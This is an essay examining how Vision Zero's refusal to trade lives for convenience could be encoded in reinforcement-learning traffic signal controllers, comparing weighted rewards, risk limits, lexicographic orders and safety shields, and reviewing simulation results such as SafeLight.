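The argument mostly does not apply to signal timing. A longer all-red interval costs almost nothing to install, and it uses up drivers' time, which a health service could not have spent on cancer screening. Some of that time is working time, and losing it costs the economy something. But the main conflict here is between lives and convenience, because little money that could have saved other lives is at stake.

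Richard Allsop objected in 2005 that convenience matters too. People use roads to work, see friends and live full lives, so in his view they can reasonably accept some risk of death in return. Beate Elvebakk made a related comparison with skiing and swimming, which kill people every year but prompt few calls for regulation. The comparison is weak for a junction because skiers choose the slope, whereas most people who cross a road have no other way to reach the far side, and a careful pedestrian can die through someone else's mistake. Even people who take risks for pleasure would generally choose the same pleasure with less danger.

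Defenders also say that critics attack a position nobody holds. If safety literally came before everything, the authorities would have to stop all traffic immediately. Vision Zero sets the goal first and treats each compromise as temporary and unsatisfactory. Similarly, the police don't aim for an economically optimal number of homicides, although their budget is finite, and workplace inspectors don't aim for an optimal number of fatal accidents.

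This makes Vision Zero coherent, but an authority that compromises today is still trading lives for something else, whatever it hopes to do later. The trade has a rate even if nobody writes it down. Ignoring injuries, an engineer who protects the turns at the example junction adds about 34,500 hours of delay a year to prevent 0.02 deaths, and so treats preventing a death as worth at least 1.7 million hours. An engineer who leaves the turns permitted treats it as worth less. Calling the compromise temporary matters a good deal because it affects what the authority must do next, but it doesn't determine how an engineer should time the signals now.

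### Whether the goal is irrational

Another objection is that aiming for zero makes no sense because it can never be reached. Trafikverket itself concluded in a recent review that even the interim targets for 2030 will be hard to reach. Some writers on workplace safety add that an impossible target makes people cynical, so they do less than they would for a modest one.

In *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) tested the policy against criteria for rational goals that they had developed independently of it, and concluded that it is not irrational. In their view, a goal such as freedom or equality need not be fully attainable, as long as people can get closer to it.

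A goal should also be precise enough to guide action, and Vision Zero only partly meets this standard. It specifies a direction (fewer deaths and serious injuries) and an end point (none), but no date. Others have found it unclear exactly who must do what. Lind and Schmidt argued in 2000 that the strategy behind it was vague and hard to relate to, especially for regional and local bodies. Sweden responded by adding interim targets with dates and numbers.

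The argument that Vision Zero is irrational therefore seems to fail, at least for a national policy. Research on motivation supports the idea that a hopelessly distant goal can discourage people, but harder goals generally produce more effort until they seem out of reach. There is little sign that Vision Zero has made Swedish road engineers give up. Discouragement isn't a problem for software, but imprecision is, because a controller must be given a number or a rule and can't interpret a vague goal sensibly as a traffic engineer can.

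### Whether seconds can add up to a death

At the federal rate, 2.3 billion one-second delays equal one death. Philosophers disagree about whether any number of such small losses could equal a death.

Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that enough small harms can outweigh a death, using headaches rather than delays as his example. Most people agree that one death is less bad than some large number of slightly lesser harms, such as a million people losing both legs. That is less bad than a still larger number of people losing one leg, and so on, by small steps, down to a vast number of mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Norcross also pointed to speed limits. A lower national limit would save many lives, but most people oppose it for the sake of convenience and don't think this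 makes them immoral.

T. M. Scanlon argued the opposite in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician is trapped in a television transmitter and suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do it however many people are watching, because a policy must be justifiable to each person separately and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's. By the same reasoning, no driver who waits an extra second has a complaint as strong as that of the person who would otherwise die.

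But we can also ask whether each person would accept the delay before anyone knows who will die. Suppose the same 40,000 people use the junction every day, and a signal change that delays each of them by one second a day prevents one death every 155 years. Each person gives up six minutes a year to reduce their annual risk of death by 1 in 6.2 million. Some would sensibly refuse, and an engineer who decided against the change could justify that decision to every one of them in advance. Followers of Scanlon disagree about whether such a decision should be justified to people before it is known who will die.

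It helps only if the risk is spread evenly, which at junctions it rarely is. If 4,000 of the 40,000 are on foot and bear all the risk, each of them faces ten times the danger they would if everyone shared it equally, while the other 36,000 get most of the time saved. The pedestrians could then reject the bargain even in advance. This seems a better defence of Vision Zero than the claim that seconds of delay can never add up to outweigh a death, because it doesn't depend on which step in Norcross's argument fails.

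Vision Zero in effect breaks the chain at the line between injuries that heal and injuries that don't. Where that line falls is partly a convention. Swedish authorities now count an injury as serious if it leaves at least 1% permanent medical impairment, which can include lasting whiplash.

### Cost-benefit analysis in Sweden

Sweden kept using cost-benefit analysis in transport planning after it adopted Vision Zero. *Economic Analysis and Investment Priorities in Sweden’s Transport Sector* (Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as a pillar of national transport policy, with roots in the road administration of the 1970s. Trafikverket's *Analysmetod och samhällsekonomiska kalkylvärden för transportsektorn* (2024) contains the current guidelines. Trafikverket's appraisal tool for roads, EVA, covers both crashes and travel time at signalised junctions, according to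 the manual for its 2026 version. The government also requires Trafikanalys to estimate the monetary cost of the harm that traffic does to others each year, most recently in *Transportsektorns samhällsekonomiska kostnader för 2025* (2026).

Both ways of thinking appear in Trafikverket's *Normalvärden och förbättringsåtgärder trafiksäkerhet*, the manual for the safety half of the model. Its stated purpose is to document how the agency describes and values the safety effects of road investments and regulations. On the next page, the manual describes deaths in road traffic as unacceptable.

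In its manual, Trafikverket forecasts far more deaths than it would if it were certain of reaching zero. For appraisals, it assumes that deaths fall by 2% a year if traffic stays constant. At that rate, halving them would take 34 years, while the government's target is to halve them in about twelve. In the manual's example, traffic grows by 1.5% a year, so deaths fall by only about 0.5% a year. Trafikverket deliberately chose a slower decline than the historical trend. This helps safety projects, because a project can prevent more deaths if more are forecast.

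Andersson and colleagues report that projects with a better ratio of net benefit to cost are more likely to enter the agency's proposed programme, but they found no correlation between this ratio and a project's place in the final programme, which politicians decide. Planners also seem to trim the cost of weak projects so that they pass the cost-benefit analysis.

Vision Zero can fairly be read as setting the direction of policy, while the analysis helps to rank projects and politicians can overrule it. A less fair reading is that Vision Zero is rhetoric and that Sweden trades lives for time like everyone else. On either reading, Sweden itself uses an exchange rate between lives and time, so an engineer who puts one into a learned controller can't be accused of departing from Swedish practice.

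But in Sweden, people use these calculations as advice and can decide that a result is wrong. A controller with such a weight in its reward would make thousands of choices a day without anyone checking them. Sweden's practice therefore supports using an exchange rate between deaths and delay to review a timing plan much more strongly than it supports letting software apply one at every green light.

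### Delay that harms health

A delay can cause a death if it makes an ambulance late. In its 2024 guidance, the US Department of Transportation describes the effect of ambulance delays on survival from cardiac arrest as fairly predictable, and it allows applicants to count improved survival as a benefit of removing the delay.

Delays to ambulances can cause about as many deaths as crashes do. Suppose an ambulance passes through the example junction on its way to five cardiac arrests a year, a longer signal cycle delays it by ten seconds each time, and each minute of delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by two percentage points. The delays would then cause 0.017 deaths a year, compared with 0.02 from crashes. If the longer cycle prevented all the crash deaths, it would save a net 0.003 lives a year.

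An engineer can weigh these deaths against each other without breaking the rule on exchange, because lives are at stake either way. It is better still if the signal can detect the ambulance and clear its path. The department tells applicants not to claim the benefit where emergency vehicles already have priority and can keep up their normal service. Priority may not be enough if a long queue blocks the road, so the length of the queue ahead of an ambulance is a safety matter in a way that the average wait is not.

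Queues also produce exhaust containing fine particles that damage people's health. Vision Zero covers only injuries from traffic accidents, but its ban on exchanging life and health for other benefits would be hard to defend if it didn't cover illness that the same signal made worse. Both effects should count as safety effects. The rest of the delay, which for most drivers means getting home slightly later, should be counted separately.

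### Whose delay counts

That account still has to include everyone who is delayed. Alsaqabi's reward counts stationary cars, so it gives a driver alone the same weight as a family of four and gives no weight to people waiting to cross. The US Department of Transportation counts people. In its slides, it assumes an average of 1.52 people per car, and its 2024 guidance doubles the value of time spent walking, cycling, waiting or standing in a crowded bus. Caltrans confirms that the doubling for waiting still applies in 2026.

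| Who waits for one minute | Weight if the controller counts vehicles | Federal value of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average car, 1.52 people | 1 | $0.55 |
| Bus with 40 seated passengers | 1 | $14.53 |
| One person waiting to cross | 0 | $0.73 |

Under the federal values, a single pedestrian at the kerb should count for more than an average car, and a full bus for as much as 26 cars. The values count some time double because a minute feels longer in some conditions than in others. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Transportation Cost and Benefit Analysis II* also treats travel time as a cost that varies with the traveller and the conditions. A minute in the rain at an exposed crossing is presumably worse than a minute in a comfortable seat.

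The effect on signal timing can be large. Pedestrians who have seven seconds per cycle to start crossing wait an average of 90 seconds less in the shortest Kuwaiti cycle than in the longest. If 4,000 people a day cross on foot, the shorter cycle saves them 100 hours a day. Those hours count double, so they count as much as saving 20 seconds for each of 36,000 people in cars.

Part of the apparent conflict between safety and mobility is therefore a conflict between drivers and everyone else. A controller that counted people would shorten some of the long cycles that make pedestrians more likely to cross on red, even before anyone had entered a value for a death, but it would not give left turns a protected phase at a junction where few people die.

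## Writing the priority as a reward, a constraint, an order or a rule

An engineer who wants a learned controller to put safety before delay has four main options: add risk to the reward, set a limit on risk, rank risk strictly above delay, or remove dangerous actions from the controller's choices. An option passes the test set by the first ethical rule of Vision Zero if the controller would never increase the risk of death or serious injury to reduce delay.

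Suppose that 40,000 people a day pass through a junction where oncoming traffic arrives at 60 km/h. The operator can run the signal in four ways. "Casualty" here means a death or a serious injury.

| Signal plan | Mean delay per person | Casualties a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted left turns | 20 s | 0.10 |
| Protected left turns | 26 s | 0.04 |
| Long all-red intervals | 60 s | 0.03 |
| Permanent red | Unbounded | 0 |

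Under permanent red nobody enters the junction, so nobody gets hurt there, provided that everyone obeys the light.

### Adding risk to the reward

The simplest form is a weighted sum:

reward = −D − w × R

D is the mean delay in seconds and R is the expected number of casualties per year. The weight w is the number of seconds of mean delay that count as much as one casualty per year.

Writing the priority as a reward changes current practice very little. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites a survey of 26 years of research in which 30% of studies based the reward on queue lengths, 13% on delay and 9% on waiting times. A programmer can add a risk term to any of these and train the controller much as Alsaqabi did. The simulator estimates risk from near misses, since casualties are too rare to learn from.

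Protected turns add six seconds of mean delay compared with permitted turns and prevent 0.06 casualties a year, so they score better once the casualty weight w exceeds 100. Long all-red intervals add another 34 seconds and prevent another 0.01 casualties a year, so they score better only when w exceeds 3,400. One second of mean delay at this junction adds up to about 4,060 hours a year, so each weight can also be expressed as the hours of delay accepted to prevent one casualty.

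| Weight w | Hours of delay that equal one casualty | Plan with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Under 406,000 | Permitted turns |
| 100 to 3,400 | 406,000 to 13.8 million | Protected turns |
| Above 3,400 | Over 13.8 million | Long all-red intervals |

Using US federal values, w is about 155 if every casualty is a death. If there are seven or eight serious injuries per death, and each counts as a tenth of a death, w drops to about 32 and the controller permits the turns.

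As long as permanent red causes infinite delay, it is not the best plan at any finite weight w. But a simulation has to end, so the measured delay is finite. In a one-hour simulation, cars that arrive at a steady rate and never get through wait 30 minutes on average, and permanent red is the best plan for any w above 58,000. A programmer who enters a huge weight to be safe could therefore train a controller to keep the lights red permanently.

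Every finite w fails the test, because the controller will accept one more casualty a year for any saving of more than w seconds. This can be hard to notice. With w at 4,000, the controller picks the safest of the three open plans, as would a controller with strict priority for safety. If a fifth plan is added with a delay of 200 seconds and 0.029 casualties a year, a controller with strict priority would pick it, but the weighted controller would reject it at any weight below 140,000.

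Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several aims only if that ranking uses a weighted sum of the aims. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot reproduce a strict order or a limit. Their result concerns the ranking of all policies. For any given fixed policy, some reward will rank it first. But training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

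Weights are also hard to set. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) note in *SafeLight* that signal controllers with a combined reward are highly sensitive to the weights, and each junction may need its own. Citing Vision Zero doesn't help to set them. *Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025) invokes the principle for a controller meant to reduce both collisions and congestion, but the principle is about what to do when the two goals conflict.

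### Setting a limit on risk

A constrained Markov decision process separates the two aims. The controller looks for the policy with the least delay among those that keep expected risk within a limit d:

minimise D, subject to R ≤ d

The usual way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty on risk:

L = D + λ(R − d)

Training repeats three steps.

1. The program runs the current policy in the simulator and records delay and estimated risk.
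2. It adjusts the policy to reduce D + λR, as if λ were a fixed weight.
3. It replaces λ with λ + η(R − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.

The engineer chooses the limit d, and training adjusts the multiplier λ, raising it while risk is above d and lowering it while risk is below d.

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, trained signals this way in simulations of 12 junctions in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 48 in New York. They limited how long a light could stay green and how often the signal could skip a light or a phase, but set no limit on crashes. Their controller earned 10 to 13% more reward on average than three controllers that used a fixed penalty for violations, and it usually committed fewer violations. When all three limits applied together, it earned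 only 0.2% more than the best of the other controllers.

Some violations remained after training, although an engineer could enforce a maximum green time with one line of code. Satheesh and Powell suggest making these limits hard constraints in future. Training a controller to respect a limit makes more sense when no single action determines whether the limit is met, as with a junction's yearly risk.

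If delay and risk are averaged over many cycles, the controller at the invented junction can meet a limit of 0.05 by protecting the turns in five cycles out of six and permitting them in the other.

| Limit d | Policy with the least delay | Mean delay | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Permitted turns | 20 s | 0 |
| 0.05 | Protected turns in five cycles out of six, permitted turns in the other | 25 s | 100 |
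| 0.035 | Protected turns half the time, long all-red intervals the other half | 43 s | 3,400 |
| 0 | Permanent red | Unbounded | No finite value |

The multipliers equal the weights at which the controller switched plans. At a limit of 0.05, relaxing the limit by 0.01 would save one second of delay, so setting the limit there implicitly equates one casualty with 406,000 hours of delay. Every plan meets a limit of 0.12, so at that limit λ is zero and safety has no influence.

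A limit still has an important advantage over a weight, because it keeps risk from rising when traffic gets heavier. Suppose heavier traffic doubles the delay from protecting the turns, from six seconds to twelve. A controller with a fixed weight of 150 would go back to permitted turns, and casualties would return to 0.10 a year. Under a limit of 0.05, the multiplier would rise to 200 and risk would not change. An authority can also publish a limit and lower it every few years, much as Sweden does with its interim targets.

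Lowering d to zero closes the junction, because every plan that lets anyone through has some risk. In training, the multiplier λ would never stop growing. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which concerns driverless cars, uses the multiplier to identify when the constraint can't be met. The multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. In practice, the software treats any multiplier above a set threshold as infinite. At a signal with d = 0, it would be correct to treat the multiplier as infinite for every plan that lets anyone through.

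### Limits that hold only on average

The odd policy of permitting turns in every sixth cycle results from how λ changes. While λ is below 100, the controller uses permitted turns, whose risk is 0.05 above the limit, and λ rises. Once λ passes 100, the controller uses protected turns, whose risk is only 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls a fifth as fast. The controller therefore uses protected turns for about five cycles for each cycle of permitted turns, and the average risk equals the limit of 0.05.

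If the engineer stops training and installs the current policy, there is about a one in six chance that it permits the turns all the time, at twice the allowed risk. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general problem. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in another. No fixed set of weights makes it do this. They solve the problem by giving the policy λ as an extra input and continuing to update λ after training. They prove that the long-run average then meets the limits, if some policy could meet them with some margin.

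This is a good solution for a robot on patrol. But a traffic signal run this way would offset dangerous cycles with safe ones, and the average would not help someone hurt during a dangerous cycle.

A limit on an average also allows risk to be uneven in other ways. If the limit is 0.05 and the rate is 0.04 for nine-tenths of the time, the rate can be 0.13 for the other tenth, perhaps late at night when drivers speed. Satheesh and Powell average violations over all the junctions in a network, so the network can meet the limit even if one junction has many violations. They note that their method cannot correct violations at individual junctions. The limit could also be met with all of the risk falling on people on foot.

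One remedy is a separate limit for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against combining such limits into one total with one multiplier. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that replaces λ with λ(s), a multiplier that depends on the state s. A signal could then have a high multiplier at 3 a.m. and a low one at noon. But each multiplier would still be an exchange rate, and there would be many more to audit.

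Limits can also conflict with each other. In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a driverless car to cross intersections and found that corrections for different dangers sometimes cancelled out, as when a cyclist cuts in ahead while another driver follows too closely. Similarly, a longer crossing time at a signal protects pedestrians but can lengthen the queue in which rear-end crashes happen.

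Engineers who dislike alternating between plans may prefer a single fixed plan between the two. Suppose moderately long all-red intervals give a delay of 45 seconds and 0.036 casualties a year. This plan scores better than protected turns only if w is above 4,750, and better than long all-red intervals only if w is below 2,500. A weighted sum therefore never selects this reasonable compromise, whatever the weight. A limit of 0.036 casualties a year does select it, as long as the controller may not mix plans.

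### Discounting future deaths

Most of these methods discount the future, so a casualty counts for less the later it happens. With Alsaqabi's factor of 0.995 per decision and one decision per 90-second cycle, a death about three and a half hours from now counts half as much as a death now, and one 24 hours from now counts 0.8% as much.

This does little harm when a bad decision causes a crash within the minute, because the time saved comes just as soon, but it matters for slow effects. If long waits gradually lead pedestrians to cross on red, the resulting deaths come weeks later and have practically no weight in training. These deaths would not occur anyway in a simulator where nobody changes their habits.

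Discounting also weakens a limit on risk. Satheesh and Powell, like Lian and colleagues, limit the discounted total of future risk. If that total starts at 7 a.m., risk at 5 p.m. counts for only 13% of its real size, so the controller could meet the limit with a safe morning and a dangerous evening.

Discounting gives later deaths less weight, which nothing in Vision Zero supports. To avoid this, engineers can limit the undiscounted long-run average of risk, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do. They can also discount delay and risk at different rates. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that allow this.

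### Ranking safety strictly above delay

In a lexicographic order, delay counts only between plans with equal risk. Plan 1 is better than plan 2 if

R₁ < R₂, or R₁ = R₂ and D₁ < D₂

This is the closest mathematical match to "never exchanged". *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives it from an axiom called Safety First, which describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

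The continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory excludes such outcomes. If someone prefers a quick crossing to a slow one, and a slow one to a death, continuity implies that they would accept some small chance of death for the sake of the quick crossing. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without this axiom, utility becomes a list of numbers, which people compare one at a time from the top. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to sequential decisions. They show that, with discounting, one fixed policy is best from every starting point, which a limit on risk does not guarantee.

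The order passes the test perfectly and ranks permanent red first, since zero is less than 0.03. A limit of zero also leads to permanent red, for the same reason. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such orders suit only aims that cannot be traded off, and that such aims may be less common in practice.

Tingvall and Haworth accept keeping traffic out as a way to make a road safe, so the result partly fits their view. But they consider the whole road system, and closing one junction sends its traffic through others. Many drivers would also eventually run a light that never changed. The zero in the table results partly from looking at only one junction and assuming that every driver obeys the signal.

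Counting deaths caused by delay can change which plan ranks first. Suppose that the five cardiac patients a year from the earlier ambulance example pass through this junction. If ambulances wait as long as everyone else, the three open plans cause 0.033, 0.043 and 0.10 extra deaths a year. Adding these to the casualties from crashes gives 0.133 for permitted turns, 0.083 for protected turns and 0.130 for long all-red intervals. Permanent red would stop the ambulances altogether, so protected turns now rank first under the strict order, without any weight on convenience. But if the signal lets ambulances through at once, as it should, permanent red for everyone else ranks first again.

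### The slack that learning needs

A learned controller has only estimates of risk, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Under a strict order, delay would then almost never count, and random errors would decide between equally safe plans. Skalse and colleagues therefore allow a small slack, τ, when comparing estimates. Their basic algorithm has three steps.

1. For every action in every state, the controller learns one estimate of future risk and another of future delay.
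2. It finds the action with the lowest estimated risk and keeps every action within τ of it.
3. Among those, it takes the one with the least delay.

This provably converges to the strict order if the slack τ is smaller than the smallest true difference between any two actions, but nobody knows that difference in advance. For a larger τ, the only proven bound is that the total loss of safety approaches at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.995, that is 200 times the slack.

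The differences in risk at a junction are tiny. Permitted turns cause 0.06 more casualties a year than protected ones, or one extra casualty in about 5.8 million cycles. A slack of one in a million per cycle is larger than the entire risk of the permitted turns, which is one in 3.5 million. The controller would therefore treat all four plans as equally safe and choose permitted turns because they are the fastest.

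A second algorithm from the same paper trains the policy directly. It first minimises risk, then uses Lagrange multipliers to minimise delay while keeping risk within τ of the lowest level found. Training therefore sets the limit on risk, and the engineer does not need to know beforehand how safe the junction can be. During training, τ shrinks towards zero, which brings the policy closer to the strict order and, at this junction, closer to permanent red.

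Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) want the slack for its own sake. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, they call a strict order "too rigid" because it rules out "a large cost reduction for taking a minimal risk", an exchange that Vision Zero forbids. To keep the total loss within a chosen δ, they let each decision give up at most (1 − γ)δ, which is half a per cent of δ when γ is 0.995.

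If the engineer removes permanent red from the options, a controller following a strict order selects long all-red intervals. With a slack of 0.01 casualties a year, it selects protected turns and saves 34 seconds, and with a slack of 0.07, it selects permitted turns. Slack is also a crude way to trade safety for time, because the controller will use all of it for even the smallest gain, such as accepting the extra 0.01 casualties a year to save a tenth of a second.

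The learning can also fail. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that methods of this family that rely on thresholds perform very poorly in most cases. A strict order is therefore likely to work less well in a real signal controller than in theory.

### Taking actions away from the controller

A safety filter leaves the reward alone and checks each action before the signal carries it out:

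- if the action a is on the safe list for the current state, the signal does a;
- otherwise, the signal does a fallback action from that list.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this a shield. It can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice, and it should interfere as little as possible. The engineer writes the safety requirement in a formal logic, and a program uses a simplified model of the surroundings to work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation.

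A shield has to plan ahead because a signal must start its yellow several seconds before it gives green to cross traffic. At the Kuwaiti junction, a shield would turn any request for an immediate switch into 3.5 seconds of yellow, 3 seconds of all-red and then the new green.

When the controller chooses a length of time, the filter can make the smallest change that satisfies the rule. For example, if someone has asked to cross the arterial and the controller chooses a 22-second green, the filter raises it to the required 35 seconds. The simplest filter is a shorter list of phases. If an engineer deletes the permitted turn from the program, the controller can't choose it, so the turn doesn't need to be checked for while the signal is running.

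Engineers can train the controller with the filter in place or add the filter later. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that controllers trained with the filter performed better because they learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits. Controllers that were given the filter only after training had sometimes learned strategies that conflicted with it. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), filters that intervene only at the last moment can also make a system switch back and forth at the edge of what is safe.

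Every filter also needs a fallback action for when no action is on the safe list. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a default policy for this, and notes that an inaccurate shield can rule out good actions. At a signal, the natural default is all-red, which is harmless for a few seconds but becomes permanent if the list stays empty.

Du and colleagues built a left-turn rule into a signal controller in several ways, including as a filter, a reward term and a term in the formula that guides training. The rule comes from American federal guidance. One of its criteria treats a permitted turn as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph (72 km/h), meaning that more than 15% of drivers exceed that speed. The reward term has a limited weight, so a long enough queue could outweigh it, but the filter applies at any queue length.

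At the invented junction, a filter that forbids permitted turns leaves protected turns as the fastest plan, at 26 seconds. The filter passes the test for the forbidden action. But someone had to decide that 0.10 casualties a year was too many and 0.04 was acceptable, and that preventing another 0.01 wasn't worth the 34 seconds of delay it would add. If the engineer drew up the list of forbidden actions by comparing risk with delay, the engineer has traded safety against delay in place of the software.

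### Forbidding crashes the body cannot tolerate

Vision Zero offers a way to write the list without that comparison. Tingvall and Haworth take the principle to mean that "no foreseeable accident should be more severe than the tolerance of the human". This limits the force of a crash but not the number of crashes. A junction can meet that limit while open to traffic, so the principle does not lead to keeping the signals permanently red.

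For a signal, the rule could be to allow a phase only if, wherever two movements that have green together cross paths, the cars travel no faster than people can tolerate in that type of crash. The table applies this rule with the 1999 speeds as limits.

| Movements with green at the same time | Car speed | Limit | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn and oncoming traffic | 60 km/h | 50 km/h | No |
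| Left turn and slower oncoming traffic | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | Yes |
| Right turn round a wide corner and pedestrians | 35 km/h | 30 km/h | No |
| Right turn round a tight corner and pedestrians | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | Yes |
| Left turn while all conflicting traffic has red | Any | None | Yes |

An engineer can check every phase against the rule once, before training, and delete those that fail. The controller then minimises delay with the remaining phases. At the invented junction, this removes the permitted turn and leaves protected turns at 26 seconds. The rule has no weight, multiplier or slack, so no saving in delay can restore a deleted phase.

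The rule also follows Tingvall and Haworth's idea that mobility is a function of safety. If the authority slows oncoming traffic to 50 km/h, the rule allows the permitted turn, which has shorter waits. The federal rule that Du and colleagues used allows the turn at oncoming speeds up to 72 km/h.

The rule guarantees only that no two road users with green can collide at more than the tolerable speed if everyone obeys the signal and the speed limits. A collision at the tolerable speed still carries a risk that someone chose to accept, and a small change in that speed can decide whether the rule allows a turn. The Road Safety Foundation's limit of 48 km/h for side impacts would rule out the permitted turn at 50 km/h, while the limit of 60 km/h that Rizzi and colleagues propose for future cars would allow it even at the original speed.

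The rule also leaves out how often people collide. Slowing oncoming traffic from 60 to 50 km/h would roughly halve the severity of a crash by the federal formula, which might cut casualties from permitted turns from 0.10 to about 0.05 a year. That is still more than the 0.04 from protected turns at 60 km/h. A controller that minimised delay under the rule would switch to permitted turns as soon as the rule allowed them, and casualties would rise.

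Changes of phase need their own rules. Du and colleagues found that the crashes their filter failed to prevent involved the yellow light. For example, a car was still inside the junction when the lights changed and conflicting traffic started. An engineer can deal with much of this by setting fixed yellow and all-red times, as the Kuwaiti specification does.

Speeding is harder to handle. A filter with radar could withhold a permitted turn whenever a fast car is approaching, but once the turn has green, the signal is committed to at least 15 seconds of green and 3.5 of yellow. A car at 80 km/h covers about 400 metres in that time, so the sensors would need a clear view of at least that much road. Cutting the green short would not help a driver who is already halfway through the turn.

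Red-light running is the largest gap, because the rule compares only movements that have green together. Tingvall and Haworth's division of responsibility requires designers to act when people break the rules, and red-light running is highly foreseeable. Designers have this responsibility even though Tingvall and Haworth's speeds are based on the assumption that road users are "encouraged or forced" to use the system as intended.

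The engineer could extend the rule to every pair of paths that cross, whatever the lights show. At 60 km/h, every phase that lets cross traffic through would break this rule, so the signals could never stop main-road traffic to let anyone cross. The stricter rule works only if road design and cameras enforce the limits on every approach, as in the Kuwaiti specification.

The crash-energy rule allows both protected turns and long all-red intervals, which differ by 34 seconds of delay and 0.01 casualties a year. The engineer needs a weight, a limit or an order to choose between them. The remaining risk comes largely from people the rule doesn't cover, such as drivers who speed or run red lights.

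## What safety-aware controllers have achieved in tests

Researchers who train traffic signal controllers still mostly leave safety to the fixed parts of the signal programme. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), the controllers of nine simulated junctions are rewarded for faster traffic and shorter queues, and the only provision for safety is a five-second clearance interval between greens.

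*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets three "traffic safety constraints": an average queue of at most 50 vehicles, a longest wait of at most 120 seconds, and a minimum flow of traffic. Its controller scores about 95% for safety. None of the constraints concerns crashes, so a signal could meet all three while still letting drivers turn left through gaps in fast oncoming traffic.

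A smaller group of researchers has tried to reduce crashes or events used as proxies for them. Nearly all worked in simulation, and their results depend heavily on which events they counted.

### Collisions in SafeLight

Du and colleagues tested SafeLight in SUMO at two junctions, an invented one with four approaches and a real one in Cologne with real traffic flows. Both had permitted left turns. Simulated drivers rarely crash, so the team raised the probability that a driver ignores vehicles already inside the junction. They measured safety by the number of collisions per run, regardless of speed.

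Du and colleagues built the federal left-turn rules into the learning in three main ways:

- **Action.** If the controller picks a permitted left turn that the rules call unsafe, the turn gets a red light and drivers wait for the protected phase.
- **Loss.** A learner normally adjusts itself to shrink the error in its predictions of future reward. Here it shrinks λ₁ × error² + λ₂ × Δ, where Δ measures how far its preferences among the actions are from those that the rules imply. Δ is zero when the chosen action is safe.
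- **Reward.** The controller loses reward in proportion to the same gap Δ.

The table gives averages over ten runs at the invented junction, where the controllers could choose phases in any order.

| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| Learner rewarded only for low delay | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight, rules in the loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight, rules as a filter on actions | 16.57 | 0.2 |
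| SafeLight, rules in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |

Compared with fixed timing, the delay-only learner cut delay by 61% but had three and a half times as many collisions. Free choice of phases may explain part of the increase, since Du and colleagues found that it generally led to more collisions than a fixed order. But the delay-only learner also had more collisions than fixed timing when the order was fixed.

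The safest variant had 56% more delay than the learner trained only to reduce delay, but 39% less than fixed timing. At this junction, a city with an old fixed plan could therefore have reduced both collisions and waits by switching to the safest variant. However, fixed plans are easy to outperform, so this comparison favors the learners.

The difference between the filter and the reward variant is too small to show which is safer. The filter had two collisions in ten runs, an average of 0.2 per run, and the reward variant had none. If the two were equally safe, both collisions would still occur in the filter's runs one time in four. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a true average of up to about 0.3 collisions per run. In the other tests, which used a different learner, the filter cut collisions by 94% at the invented junction and 86% in Cologne.

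SafeLight's method is now dated. Its main learning algorithm dates from 2019, its rules cover only left turns, and it gives a collision at walking pace the same weight as one at 70 km/h. Later researchers have added injury estimates and pedestrians, and some have replaced trial-and-error learning with a model that predicts the result of each possible timing.

Nuthakki also counted collisions, but simulated them physically. *Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* describes a city built in a game engine, with 46 signals and 879 vehicles. The vehicles have mass and brakes but detect obstacles only about six metres ahead, so they often hit each other. Nuthakki accepted this unrealistic collision rate to get enough collisions for statistical analysis. The trained controller cut serious collisions per run from 424 to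 106, and all collisions between vehicles from 5,082 to 1,046.

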